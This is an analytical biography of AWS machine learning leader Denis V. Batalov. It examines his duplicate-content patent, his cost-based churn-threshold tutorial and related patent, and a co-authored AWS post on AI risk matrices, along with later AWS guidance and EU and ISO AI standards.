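# Denis V. Batalov: his career and published work at Amazon and AWS

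## From a doctorate and Amazon's book products to a worldwide role at AWS

Denis V. Batalov is a machine learning specialist who joined Amazon in about 2005 and worked on book and mobile products. In 2013 he moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents computing, storage and AI services to other organisations. By November 2022 he held the title of Worldwide Tech Leader for AI/ML (artificial intelligence and machine learning). A machine learning model is a program that derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. For example, a phone company can use its records of which customers left and which stayed to train a model that scores how likely other customers are to leave.

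Batalov's record is of interest mainly because he advises companies that use AI models in their own businesses. He does not build frontier models, the large general-purpose systems at the leading edge of AI. The companies he advises have to decide what model score counts as a "yes", what a wrong answer costs and how much risk to tolerate. His few publications deal with these decisions and include two patents, a tutorial on predicting which customers will leave, and a co-written guide to assessing the risk of AI systems.

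### The biographical notes

Nearly everything public about Batalov's career comes from notes of a few sentences each, which AWS printed under blog posts and conference organisers printed in their programmes. The notes are worded almost identically. O'Reilly's *Denis Batalov* (2018), a speaker page for an AI conference in London, and Hg's *Denis Batalov, Worldwide Technical Leader, ML and AI*, a speaker page from a private equity firm, list the same three Amazon projects in the same order and with the same adjective ("exciting"). They are in effect copies of one text, presumably Batalov's own, so their agreement confirms very little. The notes are decent evidence for an employer or a job title, especially where AWS itself published them, but poor evidence for how much he contributed to any product.

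O'Reilly and Hg both describe Batalov's doctorate as a PhD in machine learning, and an AWS note uses the broader phrase "in the field of AI". The university, year and thesis subject do not appear in any of the notes or on any other known public page. It is also unclear whether he finished the degree before he joined Amazon.

Batalov appears to have joined Amazon in 2005. The best single piece of evidence is the biographical note under AWS's *Predicting Customer Churn with Amazon Machine Learning*, which has him at Amazon "since 2005". O'Reilly called him a 13-year Amazon veteran in October 2018, and AWS (2022), in a guide to its annual re:Invent conference, gave the figure as 17 years in November 2022. Counting back from either gives 2005, or the last weeks of 2004 at the earliest. The note under AWS's *Learn how to assess the risk of AI systems* also gives 17 years, which would point to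 2006 because the post treats the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as a recent event. Most likely nobody had updated the note, since AWS (2023) also attached it unchanged to that year's conference guide.

Search Inside the Book, the first of the three projects, lets shoppers on Amazon's site search the full text of a book and read the pages around each hit. Amazon launched it in October 2003, before Batalov joined, so he must have worked on its later development. The second, "Amazon Mobile apps", covers Amazon's shopping apps for phones, the first of which for the iPhone came out in December 2008. The third, Kindle Direct Publishing, lets authors sell electronic books in Amazon's Kindle store without a publisher. Amazon launched it as Digital Text Platform in November 2007, together with the first Kindle reading device. The notes don't contain dates for his work on any of these products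 or describe his role.

### A patent on copied books

A patent documents the product years much more concretely than the speaker's notes do. In June 2012 Amazon filed an application naming Batalov, then in Seattle, and five colleagues as inventors: David Azari, Tanvi Bhadbhade, Lee Miller, Alan Kipust and Theresa Hollis. The US patent office granted it in August 2014 as number 8,799,236. *Denis V. Batalov*, Patent Leaderboard's page of patent records, lists only one other patent under his name, a 2021 patent on tuning machine learning models.

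When anyone can submit a book for online publication, some people will submit one that already exists, such as an out-of-copyright classic with a new cover or another writer's novel with the names changed. *Detecting duplicated content among digital items* (Azari, Batalov and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to detect such submissions automatically, typically in less than a few seconds, before the book goes on sale.

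The system first converts the submission to plain text in a single letter case and removes stop words, such as "the" and "was", which carry little meaning by themselves. It then records every run of N consecutive remaining words, each starting one word after the last. The inventors suggest an N of about six for a short children's book and ten or twelve for a longer one. A hash function turns each run into a number of fixed length, called a hash code. Identical runs produce identical codes, so the computer can look for shared passages by comparing numbers.

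A long book yields about as many codes as it has words, and checking all of them against all the codes of every other book would save no work. So the system stores only the codes divisible by some power of two, such as 64 or 256, as the book's fingerprint. Because the same test applies to every book, a passage's code that is kept for the original is also kept for the copy. If the codes are evenly spread, a book with 100,000 words after stop words are removed would keep about 1,560 codes with a divisor of 64, or about 390 with 256.

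Keeping fewer codes makes copied passages easier to miss, though the inventors do not calculate by how much. Suppose a submission copies a passage containing 300 runs. With a divisor of 64, the chance that none of the 300 codes is in the fingerprint is (63/64)^300, or just under 1 per cent. With a divisor of 256, it rises to about 31 per cent. The larger divisor is fine for catching whole stolen books but rather unreliable for stolen pages.

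Any stored code that matches makes the older book a candidate. For each candidate the system goes back and computes the full set of codes, compares it with the submission's full set, and checks the actual words behind each match, because two different runs can occasionally share a code. It then works out two scores:

- forward score = the submission's codes that match ÷ all the submission's codes
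- reverse score = the older book's codes that match ÷ all the older book's codes

(The patent is inconsistent here. Two passages of the description divide the forward score by the older book's total, and two of the claims swap both denominators. The formulas above follow claim 17 and the inventors' own worked example, and they are the only versions that fit the scores' stated meaning.)

The worked example uses a limerick and runs of three words. A collection of limericks contains four runs, including "once man nantucket" and "man nantucket kept". A book about limericks also contains four, including "famous limerick starts" and, where it quotes the poem, "once man nantucket". The third text to arrive is so short that its only runs are "once man nantucket" and "man nantucket kept".

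| Older book | Forward score | Reverse score |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of limericks | 2 of 2 = 100% | 2 of 4 = 50% |
| Book about limericks | 1 of 2 = 50% | 1 of 4 = 25% |

Everything in the new text already appears in the collection, and on these scores the system may turn it down without human help.

The inventors' other example, a compilation that reprints three novellas, shows why the system uses two scores. The forward scores are only 10, 15 and 12 per cent because each novella is a small part of the new book. The reverse scores are 100, 98 and 100 per cent because the compilation contains all or nearly all of each novella. A system that used only the forward score might accept the compilation without review. In one version of the invention, a book can go to a human reviewer if either score passes its own threshold, so the compilation would be reviewed. The reviewer might well approve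 it if, for instance, the novellas' author had put the volume together.

A book with little overlap can go straight on sale, and one with a great deal can be refused automatically, with a notice sent to its submitter. The inventors mention that a publisher might decline a book with more than fifty per cent duplicate content. Books between these extremes go to a review queue, where a person sees the matching passages side by side, along with the scores, the authors' names and a category for the older work, such as a bestseller or a title that Amazon removed from its catalogue after a copyright complaint. The book about limericks goes to this queue because of one shared run of text, and the reviewer may pass it because it analyses the poems it quotes.

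The same system can catch honest mistakes. If an author uploads a new version of a book that has too little in common with the old one, the system can treat it as a failed upload and prompt the author for the file again.

The system matches only exact runs of words, which is a weakness because Azari and colleagues define duplicate content to include text with small substitutions, such as "David" for "John". When N is ten, each changed word breaks up to ten runs. If a plagiarist changes only the hero's name, the system will still find the long unchanged stretches between mentions. But changing every tenth word left after stop words are removed would leave no matching runs.

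The method also uses no machine learning, which is a little surprising from an inventor with a doctorate in the subject. People choose N, the divisor and the thresholds, and the patent includes no procedure for choosing the thresholds well.

Amazon probably built the system for Kindle Direct Publishing, though this is an inference. The patent never mentions Kindle, but it refers to an "online publisher" that receives electronic books through a submission service, as Kindle Direct Publishing does. According to his notes, Batalov worked on that product at some point before 2013. No public source confirms that Amazon ever ran the system in this form. The patent doesn't specify what each of its six inventors contributed, so Batalov's share in the idea is unknown.

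### Solutions architect, then a worldwide role

As a solutions architect, Batalov began helping AWS customers adopt AI and machine learning in 2013, according to the notes that AWS published. A solutions architect at a cloud company is an engineer who helps customers design systems by advising them on which of the company's services to use, how to connect them, and what the system will cost to run. General solutions architects cover all of the company's services, while specialists cover one field and join projects that depend on it.

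The start date is early for that specialism. AWS didn't open its first dedicated machine learning service, Amazon Machine Learning, until April 2015, so for the first two years he was presumably helping customers run their own software on rented machines, or doing more general work that the later notes describe as machine learning. By the time of his tutorial on customer churn, the companion to a talk at re:Invent 2016, AWS was describing him as a solutions architect "specializing in Machine Learning", based in Luxembourg.

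By October 2018, O'Reilly listed him as a principal solutions architect for AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). His morning session at that London conference is a good example of the work. It introduced Amazon SageMaker, AWS's platform for building machine learning models. Batalov was to show the audience how to set up a notebook (a web page for writing and running code), train one of the platform's ready-made deep learning algorithms, and design their own neural network with Google's TensorFlow software. The session was for engineers who had a model to build and wanted to learn how to use the tools.

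He took up the worldwide post at some point in the next four years. No announcement of it has been found, and the earliest dated mention is in the conference guide of November 2022, where AWS describes him as "responsible for the functioning of AWS ML Specialist Solutions Architects globally". It is unclear from this how many people that covers or whether they report to him. *Denis Batalov*, an undated profile from the Australian venture capital firm Blackbird, gives the same role and places him in Washington again. Hg's profile must be among the latest, since it counts 18 years at Amazon, which would mean 2023 or 2024 if he started in 2005. It also says he contributes to international and EU standards for responsible AI, AWS's name for designing and using AI so as to maximise its benefits and minimise its risks.

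Batalov's job evidently included promotion. He wrote the 2022 conference guide with a product marketing manager and the 2023 guide with a marketing programme manager, both to steer visitors towards AWS's sessions. The guides are weak evidence of his own views, but they show how quickly his team's field changed. The 2022 programme covered document processing, contact centres and tools for the whole life of a model, with "a renewed emphasis on responsible AI". In 2023 most sessions featured generative AI (models that produce text or images), and the list of themes began with Amazon Bedrock, a service AWS had launched that year to give customers access to such models.

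His post in late 2026 is uncertain. An August 2026 copy of AWS's author page, *Denis V. Batalov*, lists him as "Senior Solutions Architect, AWS EMEA". At Amazon a senior solutions architect ranks below a principal one, so that title predates the one he already held in October 2018, and AWS has evidently not updated it for more than seven years. The page therefore doesn't show whether he still leads the worldwide group, and neither does any more recent note or news report.

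## Choosing a model's threshold by the cost of its mistakes

The patent on copied books left its thresholds to human judgement. In the tutorial that AWS published to accompany his re:Invent 2016 talk, four years after Amazon filed the patent, Batalov described a method for choosing a threshold. The tutorial is about churn, which means customers leaving. A mobile phone operator wants to spot customers who are about to leave so that it can offer them an incentive to stay, such as a phone upgrade. The offer usually costs much less than replacing a lost customer, but the operator wastes the money if the customer was happy anyway.

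### The data and the model

Batalov used a public dataset from Daniel Larose's textbook *Discovering Knowledge in Data*. He calls it relatively small, at 3,333 records. Each record has 21 attributes of a customer of an unnamed US operator, including the customer's state, calling plan, minutes and charges at different times of day, number of calls to customer service, and whether the customer left. In all, 483 customers (14.49 per cent) left. At least some of the data looks invented, because the phone numbers have only three area codes, all Californian, although the customers come from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Batalov guessed that somebody had replaced the real numbers for privacy.

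He trained the model with Amazon Machine Learning, which only required uploading a file and clicking through a wizard. He dropped the phone numbers and rescaled the numeric attributes so that those with large values wouldn't dominate. He left the number of customer service calls unscaled to give it more weight, because he suspected that unhappy customers call more often. He didn't report a model with that number rescaled too, so it's unclear whether leaving it unscaled helped.

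The service trained the model on 70 per cent of the records and kept the other 30 per cent, about 1,000 customers, for testing. The model gives each customer a score between 0 and 1. It predicts that the customer will leave if the score is above a decision threshold and stay if it is below.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A prediction about whether a customer will leave has four possible outcomes, usually shown in a grid called a confusion matrix. A true positive is a customer who leaves as predicted, and a false positive is one who was predicted to leave but stays. A false negative is a customer who was predicted to stay but leaves, and a true negative is one who stays as predicted.

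Batalov first looked for the threshold with the fewest mistakes. The best he found was 0.3, where 14.5 per cent of predictions were wrong. The tutorial gives only the shares of the two kinds of error at that threshold, but an example in his second patent, Amazon's *Tuning of machine learning models using accuracy metrics selected to increase performance*, also gives the shares of the two kinds of correct prediction. The error figures in both are identical, so the example almost certainly comes from the same test.

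| Threshold 0.3 | Customer leaves | Customer stays |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts leaving | True positive: 8.0% | False positive: 5.6% |
| Model predicts staying | False negative: 8.9% | True negative: 77.5% |

An error rate of 14.5 per cent seemed useless to Batalov at first. Since 14.49 per cent of customers leave, predicting that everyone will stay does equally well. That prediction is right for more than 85 per cent of customers but identifies none of those about to leave. When few customers leave, accuracy mostly reflects how well a model recognises those who stay.

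The comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because the figure of 14.49 per cent is for the whole dataset. In the test group, 8.0 + 8.9 = 16.9 per cent of customers left, so the model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of predicting that nobody leaves. Batalov doesn't mention this. The larger problem is that accuracy, even with the right baseline, gives equal weight to a lost customer and a wasted offer.

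### Putting a price on each outcome

Batalov assigned a cost to each outcome. A true negative costs nothing, because the operator does nothing. A false negative costs $500, which covers lost revenue, advertising, administration and probably a subsidised phone for the replacement customer. True positives and false positives each cost $100, the price of the offer. These figures are assumptions. Batalov chose $500 after a quick internet search that put such costs in the hundreds of dollars. He also assumed that every customer who was going to leave would stay if they received an offer.

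If FN(t) is the number of false negatives at threshold t, and likewise for the other outcomes, then:

total cost at t = 500 × FN(t) + 100 × FP(t) + 100 × TP(t) + 0 × TN(t)

Using shares of customers in place of counts gives the average cost per customer. At a threshold of 0.3, this cost is 500 × 0.089 + 100 × (0.056 + 0.080) = $58.10. Batalov wrote a short Python script to find the threshold with the lowest cost. That threshold was about 0.17, with a cost of $50.30 per customer, even though the share of wrong predictions rose to about 19 per cent.

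The tutorial doesn't break down that 19 per cent, but the published figures imply that about 4.8 per cent of customers are false negatives, 14.2 per cent false positives and 12.1 per cent true positives. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.17 therefore nearly doubles the number of offers, from 14 to 26 per hundred customers. The additional wasted offers cost an average of $8.60 per customer, while retaining more of the customers who would have left saves $16.40.

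| Strategy | Customers who get an offer | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| No offers | 0% | $84.50 |
| An offer to everyone | 100% | $100.00 |
| Model with threshold 0.3 | 13.6% | $58.10 |
| Model with threshold 0.17 | about 26% | $50.30 |
| Perfect prediction | 16.9% | $16.90 |

The table uses the test group's own leaving rate. Batalov used the rate for the whole dataset, which puts the cost of making no offers at $72.45 and the model's advantage at $22.15 per customer, or more than $2 million for an operator with 100,000 customers. With the test group's rate, the advantage is $34.20, so his mistake understated it. Another shortcut makes the model look better than it is, though probably only slightly, because the script chose the lowest-cost threshold using the same customers whose costs he then reported. A fairer test would measure costs on a third group that wasn't used to choose the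 threshold.

Including "no offers" as a strategy is probably the best idea in the tutorial. Batalov points out that a company can calculate the cost of its existing rules for spotting unhappy customers in the same way, and compare it with the model's cost in dollars. That comparison matters more to the company than how accurate the model looks.

### A shortcut: the cost of the offer divided by the cost of the loss

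Under the tutorial's assumptions, simple algebra gives a threshold without any search. Let p be the probability that a customer will leave, c the cost of an offer and L the cost of losing the customer. If the offer always works, making it costs c whatever the customer was going to do. Making no offer costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The offer is therefore the cheaper choice when:

c < pL, or p > c/L

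With Batalov's costs, c/L is 100/500 = 0.2, which is close to his script's result of 0.17. The difference could be due to chance, since the test group was small, or to scores that don't quite match real probabilities.

The reasoning was well established by 2016. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the general principle of choosing the prediction with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome. The c/L rule is the special case in which a "yes" prediction costs the same whether it is right or wrong. The tutorial doesn't mention the principle or derive the rule, so a reader could conclude that only a script can find the threshold.

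It's easy to get the rule wrong by looking only at the ratio between the two kinds of error. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example from a widely used Python library, deals with credit. Labelling a bad credit as good costs 5, labelling a good one as bad costs 1, and correct labels cost nothing. The errors are in the same five-to-one ratio as Batalov's, but a correct "yes" is now free. Labelling the credit as bad is then worthwhile when 5p > 1 − p, which makes the threshold 1/6. (A comment in the example's code gives 1/5, apparently a slip.)

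### When the assumptions fail

The c/L rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20 in every 100 customers with a score of 0.2 leave. If only 10 do, each offer costs $100 but prevents an average loss of just $50. According to scikit-learn, a calibrated model with a large, representative dataset in theory needs no threshold tuning. Batalov's search tries thresholds on real outcomes, so the scores don't need to be probabilities and only have to rank customers reasonably well. But the company needs enough test customers to make the chosen threshold stable, and future customers have to behave like them.

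Both methods as described here also use the same cost for every customer. Perello Nieto's University of Bristol slides, *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, list this among the assumptions of the standard approach. The assumption suits a phone company poorly, because some customers spend far more than others, but the rule is easy to adapt by using a different cost for each customer. If losing a heavy user costs $1,000, a $100 offer is worthwhile when the probability of losing them is above 0.1. For a light user whose loss costs $250, the threshold is 0.4.

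The most serious weakness is the assumption that offers always work. Batalov acknowledges in his conclusion that some customers will take the incentive and leave anyway, but he leaves this out of the calculation. Suppose an offer persuades a fraction s of the customers who would otherwise leave to stay. It prevents an average loss of spL, and the threshold rises to c/(sL). The threshold goes from 0.2 to 0.4 if half of them stay, and to 1 if only a fifth do, in which case no offer is worth making.

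If offers work half the time, the saving over making no offers falls from $34.20 per customer to about $4 at a threshold of 0.17. If fewer than roughly 43 per cent of the would-be leavers accept, the operator loses money by using the model at that threshold. The tutorial contains no evidence on how often such offers work, so its $2 million saving should be read as an illustration of the method rather than a forecast.

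Even a correct average success rate isn't enough to decide who should get the offer, because customers respond differently. Suppose the offer lowers one customer's chance of leaving from 60 per cent to 55 per cent, and another's from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. A churn model ranks the first customer higher. But the offer prevents an average loss of $25 for the first customer and $125 for the second, so only the second is worth the $100 it costs.

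The standard solution is to predict the effect of the offer itself, which is called uplift modelling. The company estimates each customer's chance of leaving with and without an offer, and makes the offer when the reduction multiplied by L is greater than c. This requires records of customers who received offers and similar customers who didn't, ideally with the offers assigned at random. Batalov's dataset doesn't record any offers, so a model trained on it couldn't estimate their effect.

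### The patent on tuning models

Amazon applied for US patent 11,106,994 on 30 September 2016, about two months before the conference, and received it in August 2021. Batalov is the only inventor.

The invention builds something close to the tutorial's script into a cloud service. A customer supplies four numbers, called predictive weights, one for each cell of the confusion matrix. These can represent money, time or some other cost. The service uses the tutorial's formula, which multiplies each outcome's share by its weight and adds the results. It looks for the threshold that minimises this sum, then uses that threshold to classify new cases. It can also report the total cost of using the model, for comparison with other models or simple rules.

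In practice, the customer's weights determine the accuracy metric, although the patent's title suggests that the software selects it. If both errors have equal weight and correct predictions have zero weight, the service minimises the ordinary error rate. In one example, the customer enters weights of 500 for a false positive, 100 for a false negative, 5 for a true positive and 30 for a true negative. With calibrated scores, a threshold of about 0.83 would give the lowest expected cost, because false positives are weighted so heavily.

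In the patent, but not in the tutorial, a customer can also leave a weight blank, such as how much to spend on keeping its own customers, and ask the service to suggest a value that would produce a desired result. The c/L rule shows how this could work. An operator that loses $500 with each departing customer and wants to make offers above a probability of 0.3 can spend up to $150 per offer.

Parts of the patent's description are careless. One passage assigns a weight of 100 to each of the two kinds of error and zero to correct predictions, then adds the weights to get a "total cost" of 200. This sum is meaningless unless the service first multiplies each weight by how often that outcome occurs, as the patent's formula does.

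A patent's legal scope depends on its claims, the numbered statements at the end, and these don't include the tutorial's cost formula. The three main claims cover receiving the four weights, setting a threshold, receiving changed weights and moving the threshold in response. The threshold moves up if false positives are given a heavier weight and down if false negatives are. One dependent claim adds that the weights can represent costs to the user. The claims are therefore broader than the tutorial because they allow any way of calculating the threshold, but narrower because they require the service to adjust it afterwards. Calculating c/L once by hand wouldn't appear to fall within them.

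The description calls existing models "rudimentary" because they treat the two kinds of error as equally costly. That criticism was fair for Amazon Machine Learning, which had only a slider for moving the threshold, but not for the field as a whole. Elkan's paper had addressed unequal error costs 15 years earlier, and the patent's reference list includes a 2007 paper on them by Weiss, McCarthy and Zabar. Batalov mainly made a known method more convenient. For example, he had to run his model on the test customers a second time to get their scores for the script, and the patent lists avoiding this second run among its benefits.

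### Later teaching for AWS customers

New users can no longer follow the tutorial's steps. AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning* says the company no longer updates the service or accepts new users, though it keeps the documentation available for existing ones, and directs everyone else to Amazon SageMaker AI. AWS introduced SageMaker at re:Invent 2017, a year after Batalov's talk (BigDATAwire, 2022). The tutorial's error rates describe one small model on the older service, but its cost calculation works with any model that produces scores.

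Batalov also moved his own teaching to SageMaker. His London session of October 2018, *Building deep learning applications with Amazon SageMaker* (Batalov, 2018), was partly intended for engineering managers, but it required much more of participants than the churn tutorial had. They needed to know Python, a deep learning framework and the basics of cloud computing, and to bring an AWS account with access to a graphics processor. The published outline doesn't mention the cost of a model's mistakes.

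Both of the conference guides he co-wrote cover responsible AI briefly. In 2022 AWS explained its "renewed emphasis" on it by saying that customers wanted more guidance and tools. Of the 15 technical sessions highlighted in that year's guide, two had responsible AI in their titles: a talk on putting it into practice and a workshop on finding bias in a computer vision system. A third covered software for explaining a model's predictions.

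The following year's AWS guide listed building AI responsibly as one of the programme's five areas, but again only two of its 17 highlighted technical sessions covered it. One was a workshop on generating text "responsibly", but its description is almost entirely about producing text quickly with Amazon Bedrock. The other, more substantial session taught customers to assess an AI system's risks by estimating the severity and likelihood of harmful events, and cited the EU AI Act and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as reasons to learn how.

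## Assessing the risk of an AI system

Batalov also wrote about this approach in *Learn how to assess the risk of AI systems*, a post on AWS's AI blog. His co-authors were Mia C. Mayer, an applied scientist who teaches at the company's Machine Learning University, and Sara Liu, a programme manager in its responsible AI team. The post doesn't show who wrote which part, so its views belong to all three.

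The post almost certainly dates from November 2023. It mentions the AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November, and its title appears in the source link of *A comprehensive guide on assessing the risk of AI systems* (2023), an article published by the aggregator Plato Data Intelligence on 28 November.

### From a use case to a risk level

Mayer, Batalov and Liu distinguish three levels of risk. Model risk comes from the weaknesses of a single machine learning model. AI system risk comes from using a whole application for a particular purpose, and enterprise risk covers everything that threatens the organisation, including its finances and strategy. The post is mainly about AI system risk. A typical system combines several models, and the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A model that estimates ages from photographs poses little risk in a family album, but much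 more in a shop that uses it to decide who can buy alcohol.

The authors define risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which could include good surprises as well as bad ones. In practice they work with a narrower formula from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

risk of an event = probability that it happens × size of its consequences

An organisation assesses the risk of an AI system twice, first with no safeguards in place (inherent risk) and again after adding them (residual risk).

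The post gives no worked example, so this one is invented. A recruitment agency receives 10,000 applications a year for warehouse jobs and uses an AI system to sort them. One model extracts the text from each CV and another scores the applicant. Recruiters read only the highest-scoring fifth.

The agency begins by describing the use case: the business problem, the people involved, the workflow, and the main inputs and outputs. It then lists the stakeholders, who are its recruiters, the employers it serves, the supplier of the models and the applicants. The authors warn that it's easy to miss some stakeholders, and reproduce a chart of roles from an international standard on AI terminology. They also want stakeholders to take part in the assessment itself, but their examples (product, engineering, science, sales and security teams) are all departments of the company. An agency that copied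 these examples would not consult the applicants, who would suffer most of the harm.

The authors then suggest looking for harmful events along different dimensions of responsible AI, such as fairness and robustness. A low fairness risk might be a negligible difference in outputs between demographic groups, and a low robustness risk might be a minor disruption for users.

The agency then rates each event for severity and likelihood. The post lets each organisation choose its own scales and mentions NIST's suggestions, which include verbal categories from very low to very high and numbers from 1 to 10. The agency uses a scale of 1 to 5. It also puts a dollar value on harm, which the post doesn't require.

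| Rating | Severity: total harm if the event happens | Likelihood: chance of it happening in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | Under 5% |
| 2 | $1,000 to $10,000 | 5% to 20% |
| 3 | $10,000 to $100,000 | 20% to 50% |
| 4 | $100,000 to $1 million | 50% to 80% |
| 5 | Over $1 million | Over 80% |

A risk matrix is a grid that turns each pair of severity and likelihood ratings into a risk level. The agency builds a common type by multiplying the two ratings. Scores of 1 or 2 are very low risk, 3 or 4 low, 5 to 9 medium, 10 to 16 high, and 20 or 25 very high. In the authors' example matrix, an event with low severity and a rare likelihood is also very low risk.

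The agency identifies four events that could affect the applicants. It then deletes employment dates before scoring and sends a recruiter any CV that the first model can't read clearly. With these two safeguards in place, it rates everything again.

| Dimension | Harmful event | Inherent risk (severity × likelihood) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | System marks down people with career breaks, mostly women | 4 × 4 = 16, high | 4 × 2 = 8, medium |
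| Fairness | System marks down foreign qualifications | 3 × 3 = 9, medium | 3 × 3 = 9, medium |
| Robustness | System garbles scanned CVs and rejects good applicants | 3 × 5 = 15, high | 3 × 2 = 6, medium |
| Robustness | Overload delays replies by a day | 1 × 4 = 4, low | 1 × 4 = 4, low |

The authors suggest summarising each dimension by its highest level, so both fairness and robustness fall from high to medium. The agency would repeat the exercise for its other stakeholders, such as the employers. Garbled CVs might score only 1 × 5 = 5 for them, because they still receive a full shortlist.

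Finally, the agency has to decide whether a medium risk is acceptable. The authors leave this decision to each organisation, subject to the relevant regulations and policies. That qualification matters here because an agency can't choose how much unlawful discrimination to tolerate.

The second rating is the weakest step. The agency lowered the likelihood of unfair treatment from 4 to 2 because deleting dates should help, but a CV can reveal a career break in other ways, such as a line about returning from maternity leave. The method doesn't require testing the safeguard before lowering the rating.

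### Where the ratings mislead

If the agency could estimate actual probabilities and losses within its categories, it could apply NIST's formula directly and compare the results with the matrix.

| Event | Matrix score | Probability × harm | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned CVs, before the safeguard | 15, high | 90% × $40,000 | $36,000 |
| Foreign qualifications | 9, medium | 35% × $50,000 | $17,500 |
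| Career breaks, after the safeguard | 8, medium | 15% × $600,000 | $90,000 |

The matrix gives the largest risk the lowest score. An agency that used the scores to set priorities would address foreign qualifications next, although the remaining problem with career breaks costs about five times as much.

Most of this error comes from multiplying ratings as if they were quantities. A severity of 4 is twice a severity of 2, but on the agency's scale it means about a hundred times as much harm. Even if the agency redrew its matrix to give severe events more weight, it would still misrank some events near the edges of its categories. An event with a 45 per cent chance of causing $90,000 of harm scores 3 × 3 = 9, or medium, and has an average loss of $40,500. One with a 25 per cent chance of causing $120,000 scores 4 × 3 = 12, or high, but has an average loss of $30,000. The only way to avoid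 ranking such pairs wrongly is to give both cells the same level, and then the matrix can't rank them at all.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. Matrices perform worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, and following them can then be worse than choosing at random. Safeguards tend to create this pattern because organisations work hardest to make their worst events unlikely. Matrices are therefore probably least reliable for assessing residual risk.

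Another problem with taking the highest level in each dimension is that the summary doesn't reflect the number of risks. If the agency found ten groups that the system might mark down, each with the same 35 per cent chance and $50,000 of harm as the holders of foreign qualifications, the average losses would add up to $175,000 a year. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.65^10, or about 99 per cent. The summary for fairness would still be medium, the same as with one such group, and it would stay at medium if the agency fixed nine of the ten.

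The highest severity rating also has no upper limit, so a loss of $2 million and a disaster that kills thousands of people would both get a 5. The post doesn't discuss catastrophic risk or alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend). It mentions the AI Safety Summit, which focused mainly on the most capable models, only as evidence of AWS's commitment to responsible AI.

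The article offers a way to begin rather than a finished procedure. It describes NIST's scales as a possible starting point, says only that picking the highest level "can be helpful", and acknowledges that social norms affect how likely or serious an event seems to people. Many teams have no data from which to estimate a 15 per cent chance of $600,000 in harm, and some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to price. To fill in even a rough matrix, a team has to list what could go wrong and argue about it.

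That defence is good enough for a first meeting but works less well for the final decision, because the people deciding what to accept may see only the summary, and the post doesn't warn them about what the summary leaves out. An organisation should use estimates of probability and cost if it can make them, as Batalov did for the phone company, and otherwise should at least show the decision-makers the full list of events.

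### AWS's fuller guidance of 2025

AWS's *Responsible AI Lens*, published on 19 November 2025, covers the same ground in far more detail. It is a set of questions and suggested practices for teams that build AI applications. These are divided into eight focus areas, from describing the use case to monitoring the released system and eventually shutting it down. The lens covers ten dimensions of responsible AI: controllability, privacy, security, safety, veracity (factual correctness), robustness, fairness, explainability, transparency and governance.

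AWS illustrates the risks with software that writes descriptions of flats for sale. Its developers would need to check, among other things, whether the text is equally welcoming to different groups of buyers, whether it mentions features the property doesn't have, and whether it reveals private details about past occupants.

The Lens fixes two weaknesses of the 2023 post. Teams using the Lens assess benefits as well as risks, whereas Mayer, Batalov and Liu rate only harmful events. These teams also set testable criteria for release, and AWS says in its announcement that they base the release decision on evidence about actual benefits and residual risks. Under the Lens, the recruitment agency would have to test its system on CVs with and without career breaks before claiming that deleting the dates had worked.

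AWS intends the Lens for designing a system for a specific use, not for designing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many applications run. Teams decide which questions are relevant, and AWS asks them to treat the practices as considerations rather than requirements. It also tells them not to use the Lens as a compliance checklist and to ask their lawyers about legal duties. The Lens does not set an acceptable level of risk, so each organisation has to decide that itself.

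There is no good reason to credit Batalov with any of this. Rachna Chadha, a principal technologist, and Peter Hallinan, AWS's director of responsible AI, signed the announcement. They thank solutions architects as a group for their contribution but don't name Batalov, who was one.

### Standards work

The only evidence that Batalov contributes to ISO and EU standards is one sentence in Hg's undated profile, which describes the work as a personal focus. The profile doesn't name a committee, a standard or a date. No known committee list or talk shows what he did, so he could have drafted clauses or only commented on other people's.

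The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards jointly. Their AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. In AWS's summary, the organisation must identify and assess its AI risks, introduce controls to reduce them, and then keep monitoring, documenting and improving both the controls and the AI system. AWS considers a further assessment of social, ethical and legal effects critical for high-risk uses.

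The 2023 post could help an organisation with the first of these duties and part of the second. Auditors can certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate is evidence of a sound management process, not of any particular system's safety.

European standards can carry more legal weight because of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that match the act's requirements. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a high-risk system that conforms to it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show compliance another way.

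These standards are late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Partly because of the delay, the EU amended the act in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for a list of sensitive uses, including sorting job applications, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

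By late October 2026, the act had only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard closest to the subject of Batalov's post, prEN 18228 on AI risk management, was still in development. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It directs their developers to a code of practice, which doesn't bring the same presumption of compliance.

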